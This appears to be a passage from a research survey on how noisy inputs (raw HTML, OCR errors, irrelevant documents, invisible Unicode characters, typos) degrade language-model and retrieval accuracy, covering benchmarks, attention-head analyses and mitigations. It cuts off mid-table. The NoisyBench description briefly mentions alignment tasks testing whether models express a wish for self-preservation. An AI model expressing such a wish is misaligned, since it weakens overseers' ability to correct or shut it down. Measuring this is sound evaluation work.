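The two sets of results agree on raw HTML, which did badly in both. They differ on HTML that someone has cleaned, and the amount of cleaning was not the same. Wang and colleagues removed navigation boxes and, in the first experiment, scripts and style sheets. They don't mention removing attributes, which can be much longer than the text they surround. Here is an invented table cell in three forms:

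| Form | Text | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| With attributes | `<td class="infobox-data"><a href="/wiki/Mel_Stuart" title="Mel Stuart">Mel Stuart</a></td>` | 90 |
| Cleaned | `<td>Mel Stuart</td>` | 19 |
| Plain text | `Mel Stuart` | 10 |

The cleaned cell is about a fifth as long and still shows where the cell begins and ends. If attributes cause most of the harm, both findings can be true: HTML hurts when the tags are longer than the text, and does little harm once the tags are short and a good selector has removed the irrelevant blocks.

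This explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments also differed in model size (70 billion parameters versus about 4 billion) and in the collections of pages they used. A direct test would give one model the same pages in raw HTML, cleaned HTML and plain text. It would be run once with the same number of pages in each form, to measure the effect of the tags, and once with the same number of tokens, to include the effect of the space the tags take up.

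The tags themselves may also be unnecessary. Hua and colleagues rebuilt table rows as short lines of text, each with its column labels and the title of its section. With the same token budget, this approach produced better answers than two versions of HtmlRAG. The useful part of the HTML may therefore be the link between a value and its label.

HTML tags seem most worth keeping in tables. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test on tables from telecommunications, most models did best with HTML, though Markdown came close with 42% fewer tokens. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which compared the two formats in a search through office documents, 7 of 11 agents gave more correct answers with HTML, though the differences between formats were mostly modest. It would be a mistake to treat all markup as noise in a test with many tables.

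### Scanning errors in OHRBench

*OCR Hinders RAG* provides the most detailed breakdown for scanned documents. Zhang and colleagues built its benchmark, OHRBench, from 1,261 PDF files in seven fields, including law, finance and newspapers. The benchmark has 8,498 questions. Annotators corrected the transcript of every page, and the corrected transcripts serve as the clean condition.

Zhang and colleagues call recognition errors semantic noise and test them separately from formatting noise, each at three levels: mild, moderate and severe.

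To create semantic noise, the researchers damaged the page images and ran three OCR programs on them. Mild cases had one weak distortion, such as a slight rotation, moderate cases had one strong distortion, such as a shadow or a crease, and severe cases had two distortions chosen at random. To create formatting noise, the researchers used a program to change the corrected transcripts at rates of 10%, 30% and 60%. It added bold type, headings, line breaks and table lines, and swapped equivalent symbols in formulas.

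Zhang and colleagues scored the search, the answers that models gave when they received the right page, and the whole system. The scores measure overlap with the correct text on a scale of 0 to 100. These are averages over two search methods and two small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for undamaged copies of the pages:

| Transcript | Search | Answers from the right page | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
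| Corrected by people | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| GOT | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |

Even with the best of these programs, the whole system lost 5 points, or 14% of its score. The search column measures how much of the correct evidence appears in the retrieved passages, so the score falls when OCR garbles or skips evidence, even when the search finds the right page. On questions about charts, MinerU's search score was 16.5, compared with 70.3 for the corrected transcripts.

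Severe semantic noise lowered both search and answer scores by nearly half for most search methods and models. Formatting noise hardly affected scores on questions about ordinary prose, but on questions about tables, formulas and charts it lowered search scores by up to 12.7% and answer scores by up to 9.1%.

The effect of markup also depends on the model. Microsoft's Azure OCR made the fewest character errors of the programs tested. With its transcripts, Qwen2-7B scored 33.8, only 2.4 points below its score with the corrected ones. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 35.9 to 24.0, below the 28.5 it scored with MinerU's less accurate text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Azure's formatting tags caused Llama's drop. The OCR program with the fewest character errors may therefore not be the best choice, so testers should try each program with the model that will process its output.

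### Old documents in three languages

OHRBench's distortions are simulated. Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *MultiOCR-QA*, used errors that OCR programs had actually made on historical books and newspapers in English, French and German. A language model wrote questions from the corrected text, and six other models answered them from either the corrected or the raw text. The table shows how often the reply of Qwen2.5-72B contained the expected answer:

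| Language | Character error rate (%) | Corrected text (%) | Raw text (%) | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.9 | 59.95 | 54.26 | 9.5 |
| French | 5.2 | 57.55 | 46.10 | 19.9 |
| German | 28.2 | 16.43 | 6.50 | 60.4 |

Performance dropped twice as much on the French questions as on the English ones, although the French text had about half the error rate. This difference probably comes more from the data than from the languages. GPT-3.5 had produced the "corrected" text for most of the English questions, and any errors it left would make the English drop look smaller. On 513 English questions with text corrected by hand, another model, Gemma-2-27B, lost 20.5%, compared with 7.5% on the full English set.

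The German result is not usable because the answer key is unreliable. Native speakers rated a sample of its answers 1.59 out of 5 for correctness on average.

String matching also penalises a model for copying an error from the source text. In one German example, the raw text has "Bürgermeistet" instead of "Bürgermeister" (mayor), and the model repeats the misspelling in its reply, which a person would still understand.

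In another study of real scans, damage seemed to matter much less. For *Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Jones and colleagues, 2025), people sorted 4,196 documents into four levels, from digital originals to almost illegible pages. With the best OCR program tested, the right document was among the first five results for 64.2% of the questions about digital originals and 59.3% of those about the worst scans, and answer quality hardly changed.

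However, Llama 3.3, a text-only model, wrote the questions, so it must have worked from a transcript. It couldn't have asked about words missing from the transcript, so the test would hide much of the damage. The answer scores are also weak evidence because fewer than 1% of replies matched the reference exactly, even for clean documents.

### Well-formed but irrelevant text

Real contexts also contain material that is readable but irrelevant. *Lost in the Noise* uses NoisyBench to test how models handle such material. NoisyBench draws on eleven existing sets of tasks covering questions about documents, reasoning, tool use, and alignment, which here means avoiding social bias and not expressing a wish for self-preservation.

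The model gets each task in four versions: with nothing added, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a misleading look-alike. A language model writes the look-alikes to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are the average scores:

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat history | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
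| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Look-alikes did the most harm to every model. All of these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The averages are harmonic means, which give the lowest scores the most weight. The 8-billion-parameter model's average fell by 81% with look-alikes, largely because its score on one customer-service task dropped from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary mean fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary means are 80.2 with nothing added, 74.2 with random documents, 67.3 with chat histories and 57.0 with look-alikes. The order is the same as with harmonic means, but the losses are somewhat smaller.

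The drop in scores also varied greatly between tasks. On the three document question sets, a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 0.5 to 3 points, which is close to what *The Powerless Noise* found with its final settings. A look-alike lowered the model's score on one of those sets, MultihopRAG, from 84.0% to 33.0%. Random chat histories hurt most in the customer-service task, where the model's score fell from 74.8% to 40.0%, perhaps because an old conversation is easy to mistake for part of the current customer's request.

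The paper states that random material lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0% to 60.5%, but its table gives 60.5% for look-alikes and 90.0% for random documents.

The researchers also gave models tools, such as a document search and a calculator, and let them work in several steps. This raised scores when nothing was added but lowered them in all three noisy conditions. They attribute the lower scores to the models trusting whatever is in the context and carrying early mistakes into later steps.

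### URLs and code fragments on their own

Very little is known about the effect of URLs or code fragments alone, because no published test appears to add only one of them to otherwise unchanged prose. NoiserBench inserts both together, using a model that has seen the answer. The HTML experiments add tags, URLs and page structure together. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes leftover HTML in a "low quality" noise category that also contains false facts.

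A tester can measure these effects by removing one kind of clutter at a time from real pages. The tester saves a set of complete pages and writes questions whose answers are in the main text. A program then makes several copies of each page, one without URLs, one without scripts and one without menus, and the model answers the same questions from the original and each copy. If accuracy rises when the URLs are removed, they may have been lowering it, but the shorter page could also explain the gain. A control copy should therefore keep the URLs and lose the same number of tokens from a part of the article that is irrelevant to the questions.

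The tester should run this comparison twice, first with the page placed directly in the context and then with a search over all the stored pages. The two results can differ, because an address such as `example.org/great-pyramid-height` may distract the model but help the search find the page. The tester should treat pages about programming separately, because the code on them may be the answer.

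## Finding out why an answer changed

Removing one kind of clutter at a time shows which part of a page lowers accuracy, but not what goes wrong inside the model. When a typo changes an answer, the model may have failed to recognise the unfamiliar tokens, or the typo may have removed information the answer depends on, such as a number. More training could help with the first failure but not the second, because the information is no longer in the text. If added text changes the answer while the evidence stays intact, the cause must be how the model combines what it reads.

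### The same text in different tokens

A typo changes both the letters of a word and how the tokenizer splits it. To separate the two effects, a tester can keep the text the same and change only the split. For example, a tokenizer that normally represents "probable" as one token can also represent it as "prob" and "able" if both pieces are in its vocabulary. Jain, Day and Can (2026) call this retokenization in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*. If accuracy falls, lost information can't be the reason, because the new tokens spell the same text.

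The most extreme cut gives every character its own token. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (2025) reports the effect on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Normal tokens (%) | One token per character (%) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 | 26.7 |
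| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 69.6 | 13.2 |

The largest models lost only a few points, so unfamiliar cuts alone are unlikely to explain a large loss in a model of that size. They could explain much of the loss in a very small model.

Models seem to cope with split-up words by reassembling them. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models text split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the internal activity at every character with the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, kept the five best matches, and counted how many of the original tokens were among them. About 96% of the original tokens reappeared in at least one layer of Gemma-2-9B, compared with just over half in Qwen2.5-7B.

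A word can be present in a model's internal activity without the model using it, so the researchers subtracted the part of the activity that corresponded to the word and measured accuracy again. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this from an early layer onwards, but hardly changed when they started in a late layer. It also dropped a lot when they blocked information from passing between a word's characters in the early layers. These results are good evidence that the three models rebuild words early and then rely on them.

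The total share of tokens a model recovers is a poor guide to how well it copes. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 54% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers, and the rest of the recovery probably came too late to be useful. Timing doesn't explain every result, since Mistral-7B recovered words in much the same way as Qwen2.5-7B but lost 58.4 points.

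Retokenization can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2 7B Instruct each programming problem split into tokens in many different ways, and had the model always choose the most likely next token. It solved some problems only when the text was split in an unusual way. A changed answer after a typo therefore doesn't by itself show that the typo removed information.

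They also measured how far retokenization and typos moved the internal activity of OLMo-2 7B from its normal state. For both kinds of change, the average shift settled down during pretraining in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. But every typo also changes how the text is split into tokens, so this comparison can't show how much of a typo's effect comes from the misspelling itself.

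### Adding characters that nobody can see

The character-perturbation study also includes three ways of damaging the text itself. The first puts invisible Unicode characters, normally used to select a variant of a symbol, after every character. A person still sees the original problem. The second shuffles the letters within words, and the third replaces, deletes and inserts letters. The revised version of February 2026 gives these scores on GSM8K, in percent:

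| Change to the problem | DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B, no thinking | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 95.8 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| One invisible character after each character | 88.5 | 53.6 | 43.4 | 10.0 |
| Two invisible characters | 80.0 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Three invisible characters | 70.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Letters shuffled in every word | 90.4 | 62.2 | 40.7 | 35.8 |
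| Typos in every word | 16.0 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Splitting words into unfamiliar tokens explains only a small part of the collapse in accuracy that invisible characters cause. Qwen3-30B scored 91.4% when it received the clean text one character at a time, about 3 points below its score on normally tokenized text. Its score fell another 48 points, to 43.4%, when an invisible character followed each one. Lost information can't explain the drop, because invisible characters remove nothing from the problem. A tokenizer may need several tokens for each invisible character, which would push the letters of a word far apart and make the word harder to reassemble.

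Thinking helped Qwen3-30B only when the noise was mild. It raised the score from 43.4% to 57.5% with one invisible character, but with three, the model scored between 2% and 3% with or without thinking.

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence about the effect of lost information. Shuffling and typos both break up the normal tokens, but only the typos remove letters. DeepSeek solved 90.4% of the shuffled problems and 16.0% of the misspelled ones.

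The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods don't make the same number of edits. The typos also seem to be unusually dense. When Hu and colleagues put an error in every word, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 30 to 40 points rather than to nearly zero. Some of the typos here replace letters with digits, such as "e" with 3 and "s" with 5, which could look like extra numbers in a mathematics problem.

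### Rewriting the problem before solving it

To find out how models solve such problems, the researchers had Qwen3-30B sort its own replies to problems with one invisible character after each character:

| What the reply contains | Share of replies (%) | Correct answers in this group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate clean copy of the problem, then a solution | 22.4 | 93 |
| A faulty clean copy, then a solution | 44.9 | 28 |
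| No clean copy | 32.7 | 33 |

Two-thirds of the replies included a clean copy of the problem, although the prompt hadn't asked for one. These replies were correct 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. Copying may not be the cause, because a problem that is easy to read is probably easier both to copy and to solve. Replies with a faulty copy were correct no more often than replies with no copy. The sorting rules counted a direct translation as "no clean copy". The instructions to Qwen were in Chinese and the problems in English, so some replies in that group may have restated the problem in Chinese.

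Changing the prompt is a better test. One new prompt told the model that the problem contained many invisible, meaningless characters, and that it should remove them, understand the text and then answer. Another gave it a worked example of such a rewrite. These are the scores of Qwen3-30B without thinking:

| Invisible characters after each character | Standard prompt (%) | Instruction to remove them (%) | Worked example (%) |
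|---|---|---|---|
| One | 43.4 | 66.0 | 78.8 |
| Two | 4.7 | 9.5 | 20.8 |
| Three | 2.6 | 3.1 | 8.5 |

The paper's text describes an improvement from 57.5% to 78.8%, but according to its tables, the first score is with thinking and the second is without.

With one invisible character, the worked example raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 10.0% to 50.8%. Under the standard prompt, 95% of that model's replies had contained no clean copy. It apparently struggled partly because it didn't try to clean up the text, and a low score under one prompt doesn't mean that a model can't read the text. But both new prompts also reveal what the noise is, so the rewriting may not explain all of the improvement.

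For shuffled and misspelled problems, the researchers compared a prompt that required a rewrite with one that forbade it:

| Damage | Rewrite required (%) | Rewrite forbidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of words shuffled | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| 70% of words shuffled | 51.8 | 43.1 |
| All words shuffled | 34.5 | 35.0 |
| 30% of words misspelled | 48.7 | 47.6 |
| 50% of words misspelled | 25.3 | 28.1 |

Rewriting improved results by 7 to 9 points when some of the words were shuffled. It made little difference with typos, as one would expect if the typos had removed letters that the model needed. The 1.1-point gain with 30% of words misspelled, which the paper counts as an improvement, is too small to rule out chance.

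The rewrites also suggest that the model recovers a word's meaning before writing the word out. When the input is "the" with an invisible character after each letter, Qwen3-30B writes "the" as a single token instead of t, h and e, even when the worked example spells out its clean copy one character at a time. To choose that token, the model must already have identified the word. The researchers conclude that it recovers single words internally and that the written copy helps it understand the problem as a whole. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' results.

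The model can also recover the wrong meaning and still write a fluent sentence. In an example from the sorting prompt, a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white becomes a robot that takes 2 blue balls and half a red one. The correct answer is 3, but the reply to the altered problem gives 2. A tester who reads only the final answer would mistake this for a calculation error.

How the model filters out invisible characters is less clear. The researchers found attention heads in Qwen3-14B that focus on the visible characters when three invisible ones follow each of them. But Qwen3-14B solved only 0.3% of those problems, so these heads were not enough to solve them.

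### How typos change internal activity

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. If the activity a text produces takes many more patterns than usual to represent, or the combination matches it poorly, that activity is unlike what the autoencoder was trained on.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used this tool to study typos. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories without spelling errors. Every character was a separate token, so a typo couldn't change how the tokenizer split the rest of the word. One typo in every word still raised the number of active patterns by nearly 30%, so unfamiliar spelling can disturb a model even when every token is familiar. Llama 3.1 8B, which uses ordinary tokens, also showed more active patterns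 as the typo rate rose.

They then added typos to the questions in MMLU and measured accuracy. With a typo in 5% of the words, GPT-4o mini fell from 82.10% to 74.85%, GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.26% to 86.45%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano's reasoning often suggested that it had detected the typo.

These losses are surprisingly steep at the start. A typo rate of 5% lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 7.3 points, while raising the rate from 5% to 75% lowered it by only another 6.1. At a rate of 5%, a 40-word question contains about two typos. Liu and colleagues found that twice as many typos lowered GPT-5.2's score on the same benchmark by only 0.8 points. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, and so may typos in numbers or other essential words. It would therefore be risky to assume that a few typos usually lower scores by 7 points.

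The study shows that more patterns become active and accuracy falls as typos are added, but not that the extra patterns cause the wrong answers. The autoencoder also reacts to unusual text that has lost no information, since Suresh and colleagues could use it to tell Shakespeare and modern poetry from the simple stories. A tester therefore needs another experiment to find out whether any information is missing. Suresh and colleagues could read the internal activity of only GPT-2 and Llama, because OpenAI doesn't give access to the internal activity of its proprietary models.

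### How an irrelevant sentence weakens the right answer

Added text can lower the score of the right answer even when it leaves the question intact. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of this effect to attention heads, which are components that select earlier tokens and pass information from them to the position where the model is choosing its next token. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads.

In the example prompt, "The capital of Germany is", the five-word sentence about computers lowered the score of "Berlin" by 2.3. The single word "Calculator." lowered it far less, and the false statement that the capital is Munich lowered it slightly more, by 2.6. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, presumably because it shows what kind of answer should follow.

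To find the heads involved, they gave each one an intrusion score:

intrusion score = average of (attention to the irrelevant text × loss of support for the right answer)

A head's support is its direct contribution to the right answer's score. If a head gives 40% of its attention to the irrelevant text and its support for "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, that example contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the head's score. If its support rises, the example contributes nothing. They called the heads with the highest scores intrusion heads.

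They then divided the output of these heads into the part from the irrelevant text and the part from everything else, including the question. The first part promoted words such as "Computers" but hardly lowered the score of "Berlin". Most of the drop in support for "Berlin" came from the second part. The information associated with "Germany" was still present at that word, but the heads took less of the answer from the question than before.

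This account covers only part of the loss, and the rest must have come through other parts of the model. When the researchers replaced the outputs of twenty intrusion heads with those from a run without the irrelevant text, the right answer's score recovered 18% to 24% of its fall in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Doing the same with comparable sets of other heads recovered at most 11%.

Qwen2.5-7B is an exception. Short unrelated statements raised its score for the right answer by 0.5 on average, so there was no loss to explain.

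### Masking about ten heads

To test whether these heads affect real tasks, Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten of them per model from attending to the context when the model chooses its next token. They did not block heads that help retrieve useful evidence. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so blocking some of the text increases the weights on the rest. If a head gave 40% of its attention to the blocked text, each of its other weights is multiplied by 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7. The mask therefore removes the distracting content and also strengthens what the head takes from the question.

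They chose the heads once on simple facts and then used the same ones for two sets of mathematics problems, HotpotQA and PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. They measured recovery as:

recovery = (accuracy with mask − accuracy with distraction) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with distraction)

On one of the mathematics sets, an irrelevant sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64% to 47%, and the mask brought it back to 59%, recovering 71% of the loss. The average recovery over the four tasks was 57%. Masking the twenty highest-scoring heads, including some that fetch evidence, recovered only 31%.

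The 57% is probably a little high. The main table gives 63% for PubMedQA, but the individual scores in the appendix work out at 45%, which would lower the overall average to about 52%. The samples also seem small. On HotpotQA and PubMedQA, all the scores without a mask are even-numbered percentages, as one would expect from 50 questions.

The mask doesn't distinguish useful text from distracting text. An extra medical abstract raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and masking then lowered it to 57%. With two extra abstracts, the mask made no difference to three of the four models.

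The most important limitation for garbled text is that none of the four tasks used word salad or pseudo-words as distractions. They used readable sentences, paragraphs, abstracts and arithmetic, so the recovery rate may not apply to garbled text.

The effect of length also seems to differ between irrelevant text and pseudo-words. Kukreja and colleagues found that irrelevant text did no further harm to the right answer's score beyond about 50 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that adding pseudo-words kept lowering gpt-5.4's accuracy on its worst-affected questions up to 10,000 tokens. The two studies used different models and measures, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that both kinds of text do harm in the same way.

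### The pull towards words already seen

Models also tend to favour any token that has already appeared in the context. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this contextual entrainment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses it as a change in the logarithm of a token's probability, P:

change = log P(token, given the context and the question) − log P(token, given the question alone)

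A positive value means that the context made the token more likely.

Niu and colleagues tested five models with up to 13 billion parameters on simple facts. Putting even one random word before a question, such as "Promotion" before one about the colour of mangoes, made the models more likely to produce that word next. The probability of a word from the context typically rose by a factor of 10 to 100, but it usually started between 0.001% and 0.1%, so most such words remained very unlikely answers. This increase is more dangerous when the word is a plausible answer, as when "Asia" comes before a question about which continent Greece is in.

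Related text in the context can improve an answer instead. Llama-3.1-8B first completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia was placed before the prompt, the model's top answers included "Spanish".

Niu and colleagues also found heads that cause the pull. In a test on capital cities, putting a misleading city in the context raised its average rank among all possible next tokens from 1,757 to 38. Switching off 36 heads lowered it back to 1,290. The right answer stayed in first place throughout, so entrainment didn't produce wrong answers in this test. The number of heads varied from 30 to 110 depending on the kind of fact, so switching off one fixed set wouldn't remove the effect everywhere.

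These 36 heads are probably not the ones that weaken the right answer. Kukreja and colleagues found none of them among their 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would share no heads about half the time, so the result shows only that the sets differ.

The pseudo-word results suggest that entrainment isn't the whole story. Suppose a model is choosing between options A and H, and the context contains only strings such as "vokte". The odds between the two options depend only on their own scores:

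P(H) / P(A) = e^(score of H − score of A)

Raising the score of "vokte" lowers the probability of both options by the same proportion, so it can't put A ahead of H. But when pseudo-words were placed before a simple sum, gpt-5.4 answered 19 instead of 20. The pseudo-words contained only lowercase letters, so neither number appeared in them. They must have changed the answer in some other way, by affecting how the model processed the question or worded its reply.

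The answer may have changed because the question contributed less to it, as in the Berlin example. This remains a guess, since Kukreja and colleagues didn't test it with long stretches of pseudo-words. Entrainment may still play a part when a piece of a pseudo-word matches a token in one of the options.

### Choosing an experiment

The right experiment depends on the suspected cause and on how much access the tester has to the model:

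| Suspected cause | Experiment | Access needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tokens are unfamiliar | Cut the same text in different ways | Control over the tokens | How much harm the changed letters do |
| Information is missing | Compare shuffled letters with deleted ones in the same words | Text only | How much of the loss comes from the order of the letters |
| The model doesn't try to clean the text | Require a rewrite, then forbid it | Text only | Whether the written copy or the hint about noise helps |
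| The text is unlike the training data | Count active patterns with a sparse autoencoder | Internal activity | Whether the extra patterns cause the error |
| Certain heads react to the added text | Mask those heads and ask again | The model's weights | Which other parts contribute |

Commercial services usually accept only text, so a tester can run only the second and third experiments on their models. The studies of attention heads, word recovery and active patterns used small open models, up to Qwen3-14B in size. But Kukreja and colleagues tested another intervention on models of up to 72 billion parameters, replacing the internal state at the last position with the state from a run without the distraction. Llama-3.1-70B then scored 65.6%, higher than the 57.8% it scored without the distraction, so the replacement did more than undo the harm.

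Larger commercial models may work differently inside from small open ones. Even among models that perform equally well, the questions whose answers change tend to differ from model to model, as the pseudo-word tests showed. An explanation found in a small open model is therefore a hypothesis about a commercial one, and the tester should check it with whichever text-only experiment applies.

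## Reducing the damage

The easiest remedies are to repair the text before the model reads it or to reword the request. Both work with any model, including commercial services that accept only text. Restricting the output requires access to the model's probabilities, and retraining requires access to its weights, so developers normally try those later.

### Cleaning the input

A program can undo some damage exactly. For example, a filter that deletes invisible characters restores the original text. The filter needs exceptions, because Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join.

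Styled letters, such as bold or circled ones, have their own Unicode characters. A standard method called NFKC replaces them with ordinary letters. Altıntaş and colleagues found that styled text reduced the accuracy of their fourteen models by an average of 53% relative to clean text. The model with XGLM's tokenizer, which applies NFKC, lost only 11%, but it can't reproduce the styling. NFKC can also change numbers by flattening superscripts and fractions, so 10² becomes 102 and 1½ becomes 11⁄2. It doesn't replace look-alike letters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а".

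A spelling corrector can fix typos. A simple one finds words that aren't in its dictionary, lists dictionary words one or two edits away, and picks the one that is most common or best fits the sentence.

Reducing the damage may help most in document search. Many retrievers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that a program can compare meanings. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) tested nine embedding models on judging how similar two sentences are. The models kept 51% to 63% of their performance on clean text when 10% of characters were replaced, and 87% to 89% when 10% of words were deleted. The two conditions aren't equally severe, because replacing 10% of characters damages far more than 10% of words. But a single wrong letter also changed more tokens (2.7 to 3.7) than a deleted word did (1.0 to 1.7).

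Tao and colleagues argue from these results that spelling and OCR correction should help embedding models most and language models less. This is plausible, but they didn't test a corrector, so a builder would need to measure the gain.

A dictionary corrector can't restore a word that isn't on its list. *Close or Cloze* instead uses a small byte-level model to restore altered words. A builder can train such a model on pairs of damaged and clean text. *ByT5* (2021), which introduced the byte-level model of that name, gives some reason to expect this to work. When the training data contained noise, ByT5 adapted to it better than mT5, its counterpart with ordinary tokens, even in tasks where it had to find a noisy answer and write the clean version.

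Restoring the text requires an extra model run for every text, but only once for stored documents. The main danger is that the restorer writes a fluent but wrong word, which is harder to notice than a typo.

### When correction does harm

Even a good spelling corrector can make fairly clean text worse. Suppose it repairs 90% of misspelled words and spoils 1% of correct ones. In 1,000 words with 50 misspellings, it leaves 5 of them and adds about 10 new errors, so the total falls from 50 to about 15. With only 10 misspellings, it leaves 1 and again adds about 10, so the total rises from 10 to about 11. At these rates, the corrector reduces errors only if more than about 1.1% of the words are misspelled.

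The errors a corrector introduces also tend to fall on rare words, such as surnames, part numbers and function names, which are often what the question is about. Changing the variable `idx` to `ids` can break a program. Using the rest of the sentence to choose a word helps, but not always. Sperduti had BERT choose between real words that differ only in the order of their inner letters. It was right 96.6% of the time overall, but only 47.5% of the time for "enquire". In "I enquire, as I sit down on the floor beside him", it preferred "Enrique". The rest of each sentence was clean, so correcting damaged text is harder than this test.

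A safer corrector does not change strings that contain digits, text in code blocks, or anything on a list of the names and product terms used in the documents. It also keeps the original text so a person can check doubtful corrections. Web pages need different cleaning, which removes scripts, style sheets and long link attributes but keeps table cells.

### Changing the request

The model can also repair the text itself if the prompt tells it to do so before answering. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), a version of the invisible-character study, this instruction raised the share of replies that contained a rewritten problem from about two-thirds to 99.5%. It works best on light noise that removes no letters, and it makes each reply longer.

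Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, report that small edits to the characters or words of a task instruction substantially lower performance. They test several remedies, including self-denoising, in which the model repairs the instruction before following it. In most services the builder writes the instructions, so proofreading them once is simpler than using these remedies.

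Irrelevant text calls for a different instruction. *Lost in the Noise* tested a prompting method meant to help models find and use the relevant parts of a long context. The method raised the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 26.8 to 33.2 with look-alike documents, but lowered it from 37.2 to 34.0 with irrelevant chat histories. These are ordinary averages of the eleven task scores, not the paper's harmonic means. The paper also tried three methods that use a language model to rewrite the prompt or build up notes for later questions. They brought little improvement and sometimes discarded information the task required.

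More reasoning is easy to try where the service allows it. It greatly reduced the effect of pseudo-words on gpt-5.4, but it may not help with misleading documents. *Lost in the Noise* found that models used more reasoning tokens and gave fewer correct answers as the added text became more similar to the question. A more confusing document could both lengthen the reasoning and lower accuracy, so this doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the errors. A builder can test whether more reasoning helps a particular system by running the same noisy questions at two effort settings.

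### Restricting the answer to permitted tokens

When a service needs one of a few fixed answers, the software can prevent the model from giving anything else. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, do this for multiple-choice questions:

1. List the permitted tokens, such as A, B, C, D and E.
2. At each step, read the probability of every token in the vocabulary.
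3. Subtract a penalty from every token that isn't on the list.
4. Add up each token's adjusted scores over all the steps and choose the highest total.

Suppose that at one step the model gives a line break a probability of 0.70 and option B, the most probable of the options, 0.08. Subtracting a penalty of 0.6 from the line break's score leaves it at 0.10, still above B. A penalty of 1 lowers it to −0.30, which puts B first. Since no probability exceeds 1, a penalty of 1 or more always ranks the permitted tokens first. The method also divides every score by a temperature, which can't change their order.

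The noise in these tests was mainly irregular spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:". It lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, from 62.1% to 34.3%. A prompt that named the permitted answers wasn't enough on its own, but combining it with Token Constraint Decoding brought the score back to 56.1%. Gemma-3-1B fell from 43.0% to 0% and recovered to just over 40% with the same combination.

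Guessing among five options would give 20%, so a score of 0% means the model wasn't producing usable answers. The method therefore mostly repairs the format of the reply, with little sign that it helps a model understand damaged text. Deleting the extra space would remove this noise without any drawback.

The method adds little computation, but it needs the probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which many commercial services don't provide. Yao and colleagues note that it isn't suitable for open questions or for answers several tokens long. If the document is unreadable, the model still has to pick an answer from the list, unless the list includes an option to say so.

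### Rewarding the model for finding the evidence

A builder who can train the model can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can earn it from memory or by luck. *Lost in the Noise* adds a second reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). To earn it, the model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and a judge model compares this passage with a reference.

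The next table shows the effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, again as ordinary averages over eleven tasks:

| Training | Random document | Random chat history | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |
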